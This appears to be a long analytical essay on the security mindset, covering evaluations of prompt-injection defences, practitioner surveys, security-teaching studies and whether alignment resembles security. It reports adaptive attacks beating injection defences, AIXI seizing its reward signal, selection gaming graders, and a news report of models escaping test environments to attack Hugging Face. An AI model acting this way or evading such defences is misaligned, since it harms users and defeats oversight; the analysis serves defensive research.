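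A defence called MELON suggests roughly how much an attacker gains from knowing a defence's design. It runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and treats any action that occurs in both runs as a sign of injected instructions. An attacker who knew nothing about this method succeeded 76 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for one who knew exactly how it worked. Secrecy helped a little, but a persistent attacker could usually defeat the defence without knowing its design.

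Nasr and colleagues criticise two common ways of testing defences. Some researchers use fixed lists of old attacks, many of which worked only against earlier models. Others run a general-purpose attack program with little computing time and don't adapt it to the defence being tested. The team considers these evaluations worse than those done in adversarial machine learning a decade earlier.

The paper traces the second habit, testing a defence by running a standard attack program, to earlier work on images. Automatic attacks were far better than people at finding adversarial images, so the test was sensible. Researchers then applied it to language, where the programs are slow and unreliable and skilled people often beat them. The team held an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of cases, the automatic search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the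 human participants collectively succeeded every time. This shows that a defence can withstand the program and still fail against a large group of people. It doesn't show that a typical participant was better than the program, because several hundred people can try many more ideas than one person can.

These success rates don't measure how likely an everyday attacker is to get through. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in the tests of detectors, let them see the detector's confidence scores. They were testing whether a defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. They accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers, but many of the original papers claimed, or let readers assume, much more.

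Other papers report similar results. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that Zhan and colleagues had already bypassed eight published defences against prompt injection in early 2025, each more than half the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. On a small model, Qwen3-4B, the fixed attacks succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time, averaged over the defences, and the adaptive attacks 41.8 per cent. On another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. MELON, PIGuard and MetaSecAlign were again among the defences that looked strongest on fixed attacks, and adaptive attacks on this group succeeded up to 50 per cent of the time. That is well below the rates in *The Attacker Moves Second*, probably because the attackers,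 budgets and models differed. If so, it is another reason not to treat a success rate as a fixed property of a defence.

A defence may fail even before an attacker adapts to it. *PIArena* (2026), which presents a platform for comparing defences, found that defences that work on one benchmark often fail on others.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine differently defended systems against an automatic attacker that tried to extract secrets and revised its methods over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The most encouraging result came from the one defence that held, a filter in ordinary application code that checked each answer before the user saw it. It leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

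Zero successes in 15,000 attempts would normally imply, with 95 per cent confidence, that attacks of that kind succeed less than once in 5,000 attempts. The calculation doesn't cover kinds of attack that nobody tried, so, like a benchmark score, it can't guarantee worst-case performance. The better argument for the filter is that it removes an assumption, as password hashing does. Its designers don't have to trust the model to keep a secret, because the filter only has to recognise the secret in the model's answers. That is presumably much easier for a password than for dangerous advice, which the model can phrase in countless ways.

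Nasr and colleagues conclude that an evaluation cannot prove a defence robust; evaluators can only try as hard as possible to break it and fail. This is unusual for researchers, who are used to experiments that support their method when they succeed. The value of a failed attack depends on how hard the tester tried, and the tester is often the person who invented the defence and hopes to publish it. Nasr and colleagues therefore advise researchers to try to break their own defences by hand, and to make it easy for others to try as well.

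Some researchers are careful not to overstate how secure their defences are. *RAISED* (October 2026) reports testing a defence with an adaptive attack program that never received enough feedback to improve its attacks. Although this could have been presented as a success, the paper says that the failed run is not evidence of robustness. It claims protection only against fixed attacks and leaves resistance to adaptive ones as an open question, which is more careful than the claims in many earlier papers.

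### Knowledge, tools and incentives

The people who published broken defences knew about the attacks, but many others who work with machine learning do not. Participants in several studies have explained why they leave their machine-learning systems undefended. Their answers fall under three causes that need different remedies: people may not know about the danger, lack the means to deal with it, or have no reason to spend time on it. Most of these studies predate the widespread use of large language models, and their participants mainly worked at ordinary companies, so the studies are indirect evidence about researchers at AI companies, who probably know more about attacks but may face similar incentives.

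Many machine-learning practitioners knew little about attacks on their systems. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed people at 28 organisations, generally a developer of machine-learning models and someone responsible for security. Only five organisations claimed a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. When Boenisch and colleagues surveyed 83 practitioners in 2020 and gave them short descriptions of four such attacks, 24 per cent had never heard of any of them. The survey was presented as being about security and privacy, which probably attracted people with some interest in the subject, so ignorance may have been even more common among those who didn't answer.

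In the same survey, 65 per cent of respondents said that securing their models was important or very important, but how important they thought it was had almost no correlation with how much they knew about it (0.07). Telling them that security matters would probably have changed little, because most already agreed. People with higher degrees did not know more, and only 30 per cent of respondents had learned anything about the subject at university. Of the factors the survey examined, years of experience with machine learning correlated most strongly with awareness (0.36), accounting for about 13 per cent of the variation.

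People who have heard of the attacks may still misunderstand them. Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, recruited through a freelancing website, for *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023). Nearly half did not know about adversarial machine learning, and only one had implemented a defence. One participant's company let outsiders use its models over the internet. He believed an attacker would have to break into the company's computers to feed a model adversarial examples, although anyone using the service could try.

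He confused securing the computers with making the model withstand attack. *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes the same confusion, based on interviews and drawing exercises with 15 people at European start-ups. Participants would start describing an attack on a model and end up talking about cryptographic keys or logins. A strong security department can make this worse, because it gives people reason to think somebody has already dealt with the problem.

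Tools were scarce too. Siva Kumar and colleagues report in their findings that 22 of 25 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The exact count is uncertain because three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer and the paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28. Because large companies had released the popular machine-learning libraries, many security analysts assumed the libraries had already been tested against attack. Participants in Mink and colleagues' study said they would look for a ready-made package if they had to build a defence, but none knew of one.

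One of Mink's participants used to offer colleagues a treat if they could break his model. This is a good exercise in adversarial thinking and will find obviously odd inputs, but it is much less likely to find inputs that an attacker has computed or refined over hundreds of attempts. Only one of the 21 participants had actively tested a model for such attacks, and none monitored their models for attacks after release.

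More tools might not have helped Mink's participants much, however. A package of published defences might well have included some that did very well on a benchmark but failed against an adaptive attacker. A team that installed one of these could have ended up less careful than a team that knew it had no defence. People therefore need ways to test defences at least as much as they need the defences themselves.

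The third cause is that defending a model often brings no reward. All 28 organisations in the study by Siva Kumar and colleagues said the security of their AI systems was important to their business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. Of 14 people who told Bieringer and colleagues about their companies' goals for machine learning, 13 listed performance and six listed security. Mink's participants described projects with no spare time, managers and clients who never asked for defences, and responsibility that belonged to nobody in particular. One said a bank would not trade accuracy for security because it would lose money. Competitive pressure on companies also creates deadlines for their researchers.

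Academic researchers have fewer clients but similar incentives. One practitioner surveyed by Boenisch and colleagues had never thought about securing machine-learning systems because they were for research, not production. That is a fair reason if a model is never used outside the laboratory. Researchers who work on defences can easily produce a low attack success rate on a familiar benchmark, which reviewers can easily compare with other results, whereas six weeks spent trying to break their own method may leave them with nothing to publish.

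Incentives probably explain much of the ignorance too. According to Mink and colleagues, practitioners learned what their projects, degrees and compliance training required, which almost never included attacks on machine learning. The main exception worked for a defence contractor, where his team often encountered such attacks. He said many engineers elsewhere regarded them as a bogeyman. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners and found that those who had experienced an attack on their systems tended to have more protective measures. The attacks may have prompted the measures, but organisations with more measures may also notice more attacks.

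Newer studies are harder to find. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) asked respondents similar questions about experience and relevance. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026), practitioners tried methods for identifying how attackers might threaten systems built on generative AI. They gave the highest ratings to a method with software support and a built-in catalogue of threats, and they asked for templates and short training sessions. These practitioners were already trying to think about attackers, so the study offers little evidence about incentives, but their requests suggest that the shortage of knowledge and tools has persisted as the technology has changed.

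A catalogue helps someone who would otherwise start with a blank page, but it is a fixed list of known attacks, so it mainly supports ordinary paranoia. All the methods in the 2026 study scored worst at identifying threats that arise from how people and technology interact, which are probably the hardest to list in advance.

### When low concern is reasonable

Not every unworried practitioner is ignorant. About half of the 139 people surveyed by Grosse and colleagues thought their AI systems were unlikely to be attacked in the next twelve months, and their experience gave them some grounds for this. Only 17.3 per cent had seen anyone circumvent their AI systems, and just five replies described attacks on machine learning itself. Two of those five concerned recognition errors by autonomous vehicles, which the respondents doubted anyone had caused on purpose. Other incidents involved stolen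 computing power, data breaches and botnets, which security departments already know how to handle.

Many respondents could also explain why a particular attack did not worry them. The most common reason for dismissing poisoning, in which an attacker plants bad training data, was that no outsider could reach the data. Others said an attacker would gain nothing. These answers are the beginnings of a threat model. An organisation whose training data come entirely from its own clinical studies may be right to worry more about fraudulent emails.

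Practitioners' indifference is partly due to the academic literature, which Apruzzese and colleagues criticise in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. Many studies assumed an attacker who could see inside the model and calculate the best change to an image, but who had to keep the change too small for a person to notice. A fraudster usually knows less about the model and doesn't have to keep changes that small. Research also concentrated on adversarial examples, while companies worried more about other attacks. When Siva Kumar and colleagues asked organisations which attack would hurt them most, ten chose poisoning, six chose theft of the model, and only two chose adversarial examples.

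The attackers practitioners had actually encountered were less sophisticated. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, one respondent described job applicants who spammed a recruitment system to improve their strategy. Another described workers who felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the training data they had to label. One of Bieringer's participants had seen many criminals exploit gaps in AI systems to commit fraud, and thought the criminals had probably never heard of adversarial machine learning.

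Such cases support Apruzzese's complaint about gradients, but they are no reason for complacency. A company that reads only the academic papers might spend its budget on resisting tiny changes to images and never ask whether its data labellers want the project to fail. The worst-case question is still the right one, provided the company asks it about realistic attackers and the whole system around the model.

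Practitioners may be better placed than many researchers to think about the security of a whole system. Bieringer and colleagues found that their participants often thought about whole workflows, sometimes with several models in sequence, while academic studies tended to examine one model in isolation. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) likewise discusses managing risk through the design of the larger system and managers' decisions about which risks are acceptable. For example, a fraudster who fools a bank's model gains less if a person must approve every large transfer.

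The lack of observed attacks is weaker evidence for low concern than it seems, because people who don't monitor their models have little chance of noticing an attack. One of Bieringer's participants ran a service that let the public upload images. He knew that some users might try to get around its rules, but he was not really concerned about poisoning because the company had not observed much of it yet. Seven of the 15 participants doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability, and some of them may have lacked practice in imagining what an attacker could want.

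Changes in the technology have also made some of the old reassurances obsolete. An attacker doesn't need to compute a gradient to attack a language model, because he can write instructions in plain English. Many systems now read emails and web pages from strangers and then act on a user's behalf. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) cites a statement by Microsoft's Security Response Center that indirect prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in such material, is one of the most prevalent techniques in real incidents. A practitioner who told Grosse and colleagues that no outsider could reach his model's inputs would need to check again before connecting a newer model to the company's email.

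## Which ways of teaching security have been shown to work?

Teachers have tried to teach the security mindset through homework, card games, contests and at least one exam that required students to cheat. Most know whether students enjoyed the exercise, but few measured what students could do afterwards. Phishing training has been measured best, but it teaches a much narrower skill and had a very small effect.

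### Reviewing everyday products

CSE 484, an undergraduate computer-security course at the University of Washington, prompted Schneier's 2008 essay. Its teacher, Tadayoshi Kohno, asked students to write security reviews of ordinary things and post them on a class blog. Schneier mentions reviews of smart pill boxes, traffic lights, safe deposit boxes and dormitory rooms.

A forerunner, the University of Washington's *CSE P590 (Winter 2007)*, required one review every three weeks. Its teachers reasoned that the first step towards securing a system is knowing that there might be a problem. A graduate who has forgotten how a type of encryption works can still ask someone, provided she realises she needs to.

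The homework has changed over the years. In a 2021 version from the University of Washington's *CSE 484 / 584M*, students describe a technology and name at least two assets, with a security goal for each. They then give at least two threats, each with an example adversary, and at least two weaknesses. Finally, they suggest defences and judge how serious each combination of asset, threat and weakness is. For a smart pill box, a student might name the patient's dosing schedule as an asset, with the goal that only the patient and her doctor can change it. The adversary might be a relative who wants to inherit sooner, and the weakness might be that the app accepts changes from anyone holding the patient's phone.

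The assignment is good practice in writing a threat model. The professionals interviewed by Schoenmakers and colleagues described three activities: noticing an oddity, investigating it, and evaluating how much it matters. The assignment exercises the last two, but it gives less practice in noticing because it tells students to look for problems. The blog was probably better for that. The instructions to the 2008 class, in the University of Washington's *Example Security Review #4*, required a post or comment every week so that students would constantly think about security when they read the news or heard about new products. The 2021 homework compares this to learning French by moving to France.

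The course material states these aims but reports no measurements. Students don't have to fully verify that the weaknesses they list are real, so they can get credit for a flaw that doesn't exist and never find out. In at least one year, the University of Washington had students repeat the assignment later in the term, which would allow a comparison of early and late reviews. But if the later reviews were better, that might only show that students had learned what a good review looks like.

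### An exam that students had to cheat in

In *Embracing the Kobayashi Maru* (2011), Conti and Caroland describe a more dramatic exercise from a new government course they were teaching on cyberwarfare. At short notice, they announced an exam in which students had to write the first 100 digits of pi from memory. When the class protested, the instructors explained that they expected everyone to cheat. Anyone they caught would fail, and the most creative cheat would win a prize. The title refers to a test in *Star Trek* that Captain Kirk passes by reprogramming the simulator.

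None of the 20 students was caught. One wrote the digits in Chinese and left them in plain view. Another had noticed that the instructors rarely handed out worksheets and often asked students to use their own paper, so he wrote his answers beforehand and turned them in. A third memorised ten digits and made up the rest, correctly assuming that nobody would check all 100. The winner printed a false cover for a course textbook, replacing some of the text with the digits in a matching font, and stuck it on with hair spray.

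Like Schneier with SmartWater, the students looked for something the designers had taken for granted. The instructors also learned how hard it is to remain suspicious. They knew everyone was cheating, but they would still have let a student go to the toilet. One student suggested leaving answer sheets in the printer tray and then asking for paper, because the instructors often took paper from there and would have handed him the answers.

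Schneier's *Teaching the Security Mindset* (2012) presented Conti and Caroland's cheating exam as a follow-up to his essay on how difficult the mindset is to teach. The exam is weak evidence that the mindset can be taught, because Conti and Caroland drew their conclusions from watching the students and from a group discussion. They say that students remember such exercises for a long time and learn from them how to evaluate a system, but they tested neither claim. They also admit that they didn't try very hard to catch anyone, so the fact that no student was caught is little evidence of how well the students cheated.

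The students' inventiveness may show that they could already think like attackers and only needed permission to do so. This fits Yudkowsky's suggestion that some people have an "off-switch" for this kind of thinking. The instructors had told the class to cheat, because leaving students to think of it themselves would have put them in an unfair ethical dilemma. That was surely the right decision, but it means the exam could not show who would have spotted the weaknesses without a prompt.

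The exam was part of a longer course in which students also picked padlocks, listed alternative uses for a fork and studied how researchers had defeated San Francisco's parking meters. These lessons are cheap, and a research group could try one in an afternoon.

### Card games and capture-the-flag exercises

Threat-modelling card games let a team practise finding threats to its own system. In Elevation of Privilege, which Adam Shostack created at Microsoft, players start with a diagram of the system. Each card describes a threat from one of six categories: impersonating someone, tampering with data, denying one's actions, leaking information, making the system unavailable and gaining privileges one should not have. A player scores by explaining how the threat could affect the system. The Security Cards, from the University of Washington, prompt players to consider broader questions, such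 as who might want to attack the system and what resources those attackers would have.

Card games get quiet team members to speak and give people somewhere to start. But a deck that lists technical threats is another fixed catalogue, so it mainly trains ordinary paranoia. Cards about motives may help with threats that arise from how people and technology interact, which every method in the 2026 threat-modelling study handled worst. The main argument for the games is that the exercise looks sensible. A proper test would measure whether people who had played found more threats in a new design, without the cards, than colleagues who had never played.

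In a capture-the-flag exercise, players break into a prepared system to find a hidden string. Finding it proves that the attack worked, so they get the quick feedback that everyday work rarely provides. But they know in advance that there is a flaw and that somebody expects them to find it, which is rarely true at work. The exercises therefore train people to investigate flaws much more than to notice them. Most end when the attacker gets in, so players don't have to work out how to redesign the system.

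*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, by Kakkad and colleagues, summarises several earlier studies of these exercises, with encouraging results for student motivation. Nelson and Shoshitaishvili built a whole course around such challenges. Students found it arduous, but most said they had learned something new. Other studies reported that competitive games increased students' interest in security.

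### Twelve professionals and fifteen students

In February 2026, Kakkad and colleagues reported two studies that bear directly on machine learning. For the first, they surveyed 12 professionals recruited at a conference for women in cybersecurity and through a university's alumni network. They report that people with security education or work experience were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no difference. They conclude that machine-learning engineers need more security education.

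The conclusion may be right, but the survey doesn't support it. The survey measured concern by asking participants how relevant they thought security was to machine learning. The appendix lists how many people gave each answer, so readers can check the statistics.

| Background | Called security "extremely relevant" | Figure in the paper | p-value from the same counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security education | 1 of 7 with it, 3 of 5 without | 0.035 | 0.07 |
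| Security work experience | 3 of 9 with it, 1 of 3 without | 0.017 | 0.80 |
| Machine-learning education | 3 of 4 with it, 1 of 8 without | 0.056 | 0.07 |
| Privacy education | 1 of 5 with it, 3 of 7 without | 0.001 | 0.73 |

Kakkad and colleagues used Fisher's exact test to check whether background and opinion were related. Its p-value is the probability, if the two were unrelated, of getting the observed counts or any others that are no more likely. The paper's formula gives only the probability of the observed counts, which can be tiny even for an ordinary result. A fair coin tossed 1,000 times has only a 2.5 per cent chance of landing heads exactly 500 times, but 500 heads is no reason to suspect the coin. The paper also contains arithmetic errors. For privacy education, the printed formula comes to 0.177, not the reported 0.001.

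When the p-values are calculated correctly, none of the four falls below the usual threshold of 0.05. Security education and machine-learning education have almost the same p-value, so the contrast between them disappears. The appendix labels the machine-learning counts with another question's number, but the result matches the one the paper reports for education. The direction of the security-education result also fits the paper's conclusion poorly, because people with security education were less likely to choose "extremely relevant", though the six who didn't choose it all chose "moderately relevant".

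The number of tests is another reason for caution. The paper's main table has six, and if no background had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 26 per cent chance that at least one p-value fell below 0.05. A much larger survey could solve that problem but would not show causation, because people who already worry about attacks may be more likely to take security courses. It also would not measure skill, and Boenisch and colleagues found that people who think security is important don't necessarily know much about it.

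For the second study, Kakkad and colleagues built two exercises for picoCTF, a popular teaching platform, and paid 15 Carnegie Mellon students $50 each to try them. They had advertised for security or capture-the-flag enthusiasts. Ten of the 15 specialised in information security, 14 had used such platforms before, and only two named artificial intelligence as a speciality.

In the first exercise, students typed sentences into a bakery's product classifier, which retrained itself after each one. They won when it was more than 80 per cent confident about six test sentences. This exercise teaches how training data shape a model, but it isn't an attack. The second exercise was a poisoning attack on the bakery's chatbot, which learned from its conversations. Students had to send it messages that would make it mistake one particular cookie for another product. They had 15 minutes for each exercise.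 Twelve of the 15 students solved the first, and nobody solved the second.

Afterwards, more students agreed that capture-the-flag exercises were a good way to learn about subjects such as machine learning, and more disagreed that machine learning and security were unrelated. Slightly fewer agreed that the exercises were good for learning security. Kakkad and colleagues conclude that the approach "effectively engages interest" in attacks on machine learning.

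That description fits the students' answers, but the answers are not evidence of skill. The students were enthusiasts, the researchers were paying them, and there was no comparison group. No student managed the attack that the second exercise was meant to teach. They may still have learned something by failing, and 15 minutes is very short, though eight of them said it was enough. Kakkad and colleagues propose a series of exercises that get harder, with hints for beginners and defence techniques at the top level. Including defence techniques would bring the exercises closer to what a machine-learning researcher needs.

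### A trial with nearly 20,000 staff

The evidence on phishing training is much better. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed an eight-month experiment with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a Californian medical centre. Each month, the security team sent every employee a fake phishing message. The messages used ten different lures, such as a shared document, a parking ticket or a change to the holiday policy. Anyone who clicked the link failed the test.

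The experimenters randomly assigned staff to five groups of about 3,950. When people in the control group clicked, they saw only an ordinary error page. People in the other four groups saw either a page to read or an interactive exercise, which gave either general advice or advice about the message they had just fallen for. Staff stayed in the same group throughout, so differences between the groups should reflect the training.

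The training worked only slightly. On average, the failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the trained groups than in the control group, or about 17 fewer clicks for each message sent to 1,000 people. After adjusting for the lures and other factors, Ho and colleagues estimate that training cut the odds of clicking by 9.5 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval, 5.0 to 13.7). The choice of lure mattered far more. Only 1.8 per cent of recipients fell for a fake request to reset an Outlook password, while 30.8 per cent fell for a fake holiday policy. By the end of the study, 56 per cent of staff had clicked at least once.

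These differences show why the control group was necessary. If a company sent the holiday message in January and the password message in August, its failure rate would fall from 30.8 to 1.8 per cent, and it might credit a training course that had no effect. Teachers who compare students' work at the start and end of a course can make the same mistake if the second task is easier.

Part of the explanation is that few people paid attention. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24 per cent of them. People who completed an interactive session had 19 per cent lower odds of failing later than people who received one but didn't finish it. They may have learned more, or they may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues favour the first explanation, because finishing a page of static advice showed no similar benefit. Each additional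 static session that people completed was associated with 18.5 per cent higher odds of failing, but this doesn't show that the advice did harm, since only people who kept clicking could complete several sessions.

The same employees also had to take a yearly online security course, largely about phishing and similar deception. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently people had completed the course and how often they clicked. This part of the study was not randomised, because the date people took the course depended mostly on when they had joined. It also compared recent training with earlier training rather than with no training, so it would miss a benefit that never faded. But a permanent benefit is unlikely, since earlier research suggests that people's scores on security quizzes fall back within a few months.

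AI companies should therefore expect little protection from a standard annual course. They may still need one to satisfy a regulator or an insurer, and new staff can learn from it whom to call when something goes wrong. The time and money would be better spent on measures that still work when somebody clicks a phishing link, such as login methods that do not give a fake website credentials it can use.

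The trial is less informative about teaching researchers to design secure systems. Recognising a fraudulent email during a busy day depends on attention, whereas a designer can take an hour to think about what an attacker might do. Researchers who volunteer for a course will probably also spend more than ten seconds on it. But almost all the evidence for product reviews and capture-the-flag exercises comes from classrooms, and those results may not carry over to work. Many laboratory studies had found that phishing training improved people's performance on tests, but the large benefits mostly vanished in randomised trials in real workplaces.

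### Courses for AI researchers

Several organisations now offer longer courses that combine security with machine learning. The first AI Security Bootcamp ran for four weeks in London in August 2025, with funding from Open Philanthropy. It was for AI safety researchers and engineers who had a working knowledge of machine learning but were early in learning security. The organisers covered all expenses and said they hoped participants would leave with "a well-practiced security mindset".

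The London course covered cryptography and networks first, then the security of AI hardware and suppliers, and then attacks on models, such as hidden triggers planted in training data. Most days started with a lecture or a close look at a serious vulnerability, followed by exercises in pairs. In the last week, each participant worked with a mentor to build a defence, reproduce a well-known attack in a controlled setting or break into a system with its owner's permission. Participants did not have to build a defence, although that option is closest to the work researchers do.

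The second round, in Singapore in April 2026, lasted seven days, had 10 to 12 places and was mainly for experienced security professionals. Applicants had to complete a short work exercise and a 30-minute interview, but did not need machine-learning experience. On the first day, participants wrote a threat model for an AI system that they would attack and defend later in the week, so they could find out whether they had anticipated the right attacks. Other days covered designing closed test environments, protecting weights and RAND's report.

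The call for applications to the second AI Security Bootcamp includes no results from the first and doesn't explain the change of audience. The organisers may simply have seen more demand from security professionals, or expected them to be useful sooner. The second round taught AI to people who already knew security, so even excellent results from it would not show that machine-learning researchers can acquire a security mindset.

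Each day of a bootcamp from the AI Security Forum starts with a historical incident that succeeded because a particular control was missing, and participants spend most of the day building that control in a lab. This partly addresses Bellovin's complaint about the lack of case studies, and it gives more practice in building defences than most capture-the-flag exercises do. But the teacher has already chosen the incident and the solution, so participants don't have to work out what is missing.

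Universities have also started courses. Chalmers, a technical university in Sweden, offers *AISec* (2026), a doctoral course for at most 20 students. The University of Warwick's *AI Security & Safety* (2026) is an eight-week summer programme open to all researchers. It costs £3,000, and scholarships are available. These courses suggest that researchers want to learn about security, but enrolment doesn't measure skill, just as enthusiasm didn't at Carnegie Mellon.

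### Ranking the evidence

Phishing training has the strongest evidence. A large randomised trial found that it helps a little. The annual awareness course has the next strongest, with extensive but non-randomised data that show no clear benefit. Several small studies of capture-the-flag exercises mostly measured interest and what students thought they had learned. The evidence for the cheating exam is limited to one class of 20 and a group discussion. One university has long used product reviews and has plenty of student work from them, but there is no published measure of improvement. Card games and the new bootcamps are plausibly designed but have little evidence to support them.

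This ranking is based on strength of evidence and is a poor guide to what a research group should try first. Product reviews are probably the best choice, despite their low rank, because they need few resources and resemble the decisions researchers make. A team could review its own training pipeline instead of a pill box, then ask a security specialist which of the weaknesses it found are real, which would provide the feedback missing from the homework.

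Finding out whether any teaching method changes how researchers design systems would require a randomised trial with machine-learning researchers. Half would take the security course, and half would take an equally long course on something else, such as writing faster code. Six months later, everyone would receive a design task that did not mention security, such as planning a system that lets outside contractors add training data and gives a model access to internal documents.

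The task would contain several opportunities for an attacker. Judges who did not know which course each participant had taken would record how many of these the design avoided and whether the participant had raised them unprompted. The organisers would then ask everyone to revise their designs with security in mind. If trained researchers did better only after this request, the course would have improved their ability to investigate problems but not their habit of noticing them. A red team with a fixed number of hours could attack a sample of the finished designs to check the judges' scores against what an attacker could do. The trial would also need several tasks of known difficulty, assigned at random, for the same reason that UC San Diego Health needed to control for its lures.

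Such a trial needs fewer people if the course has a large effect. Suppose 30 per cent of untrained researchers would notice a particular weakness, and the course raises this to 50 per cent. With about 93 people in each group, the trial would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. If the course raised it only to 35 per cent, each group would need nearly 1,400 people. A bootcamp with 12 places would have to run eight times to train even 93 people, so several courses would probably have to pool their participants.

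Courses with more qualified applicants than places could start measuring their effect now by choosing among those applicants at random and giving the same design task to those admitted and those turned away. The organisers could also compare the two groups' real design documents a year later, if the applicants' employers consent. That comparison matters most, because someone who does well on a test may still leave the security section blank when a deadline is close.

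## What can security specialists and alignment researchers teach each other?

The AI Security Bootcamp taught security to AI safety researchers in its first round and AI to security professionals in its second. Both groups study systems that may fail in ways their designers did not foresee, so they ought to have something to teach each other. How much they can learn from each other depends on whether making an AI system pursue what its developers intend is like defending a computer against attackers. Yudkowsky thinks it is, but other researchers think the comparison holds for only some parts of alignment research.

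### Is alignment like security?

*AI safety mindset*, a page on the reference site Arbital, where Yudkowsky and others explained ideas about alignment, argues that designers of AI systems need to examine their own work as an attacker would. The argument is roughly that a powerful AI system searches through many possible actions for the ones that score best on its measure of success. That measure probably differs somewhere from what the developers want, and a strong search will tend to find the places where the two differ, because some of the highest scores may lie there. An attacker also looks for gaps between what a designer intended and what a system does.

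The main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an intelligent agent. AIXI takes whatever actions will bring it the highest reward signal. Hutter imagined that programmers would control the signal and so get the behaviour they wanted. Nick Hay, one of his students, pointed out that AIXI could get even more reward by taking control of the signal from them. AIXI would still be working exactly as defined. Hay had noticed the same sort of thing as Schneier did when he thought of painting SmartWater on someone else's valuables.

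A proposal by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber has a similar flaw. He suggested that an AI system rewarded for getting better at compressing its sensory data would do science and create art. Understanding the world does make data easier to compress, but the system would earn far more reward by building devices that encrypt long strings of zeros and later reveal the key. The data would look random and hardly compress at all until the key arrived, then shrink to almost nothing.

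Predicting what such a system will do is therefore a larger claim than it seems. Predicting that it will do science, for example, means claiming that nothing else it could do would score higher. Cryptographers face the same difficulty. Unlike a bridge builder, who needs to find one design that stands up, a cryptographer needs a design that defeats every attack an opponent could think of, and nobody can prove that a design does this by trying attacks one at a time.

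People are also bad at checking such claims about their own work. Philip Zimmermann, who created the encryption program PGP, invented a cipher at college that he believed no government could break. Years later he found it in introductory textbooks as a simple code-breaking homework exercise. According to Arbital, designers make such mistakes because they imagine an opponent who looks at the scrambled text and gives up.

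Designers should presume a new scheme is broken until it has survived a sustained attack. They should prefer schemes simple enough to reason about mathematically, since extra complexity can weaken a scheme. In 1926 the makers of the German Enigma cipher machine added a part called a reflector, which scrambled each letter further but also meant that no letter could ever be encrypted as itself, and this greatly helped codebreakers. Designers should also take unusual failures seriously. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, treat any bug that crashes a program as a security flaw, because it shows that the code can behave in ways they didn't intend.

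Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objected in 2023 that training an AI system to have good values usually involves no adversary, because the mathematical principles that govern training don't seek out and exploit flaws as an attacker would. In his view, the real research question is how to build a system that doesn't game its specifications. He thought researchers had already made enormous progress on this, mostly by first training large models on a lot of text. He cited work showing that, with enough of this early training, the language model RoBERTa stopped relying on shortcuts in a small set of later examples and began to generalise from them in a linguistically sensible way.

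Pope added that a security mindset seemed a terrible approach to raising children with good values. One reader suggested that he look into childproofing a house, but admitted that this had little to do with values. Childproofing is the household version of containment, and a parent can lock the medicine cabinet without treating the child as an enemy in every conversation.

The same reader mainly replied that even if the training process is neutral, the system it produces may not be. A misaligned system, meaning one that pursues something its developers did not intend, can analyse their safeguards and look for ways round them. The reader also believed that most combinations of training data and objective would produce a misaligned system. If so, developers would need the security mindset well before any adversary existed, while still choosing what to train on.

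Pope agreed that a misaligned system would be an adversary and that the security mindset would then be appropriate, but he did not accept that researchers could learn much about training from this. The remaining disagreement is about how often training goes wrong.

A simple calculation shows why both of them have a point. Suppose that one answer in a thousand is bad but mistakenly gets full marks from an automatic grader, and that no other answer gets full marks. An answer picked at random has a 0.1 per cent chance of being one of these bad ones. But if a system produces 5,000 independent answers and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 99.3 per cent chance that it keeps a bad one. Selecting hard enough for a high score has much the same effect as trying to deceive the grader, even if nobody intends to.

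Pope's argument about early training is, in effect, that the starting odds can change. If only one answer in ten million were bad in this way, the same selection would keep one about 0.05 per cent of the time. Researchers have to find out by experiment which figure is closer to real training. The analogy with security gives them a reason to look for the grader's mistakes, but they can't use it to estimate how common those mistakes are.

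Pope's objection therefore applies only to the fairly limited task of choosing the data and objectives that shape a system's values. It does not apply to a finished system whose values nobody has verified. Developers have to test that system, monitor it and limit what it can reach, and since they can't be sure it is aligned, they need to plan for the possibility that it isn't. The objection also doesn't apply to people who try to jailbreak a model or steal its weights, because they are adversaries in the ordinary sense.

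Containment is already a practical problem. A New York Times investigation, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), reports that OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environments that year and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI needed limits that would hold against its own systems, whatever caused the behaviour.

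### What alignment researchers can borrow

People who doubt the analogy might still want some of the habits security specialists have developed for settling arguments. Two posts on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers write, proposed adopting such habits. In 2022 a security professional writing as elspood drew lessons for alignment from more than twenty years of software failures. One was that a system will probably suffer any failure that nobody designed it to withstand. Another was that lists of forbidden behaviour are worth making but will never be complete, which is close to Yudkowsky's criticism of ordinary paranoia.

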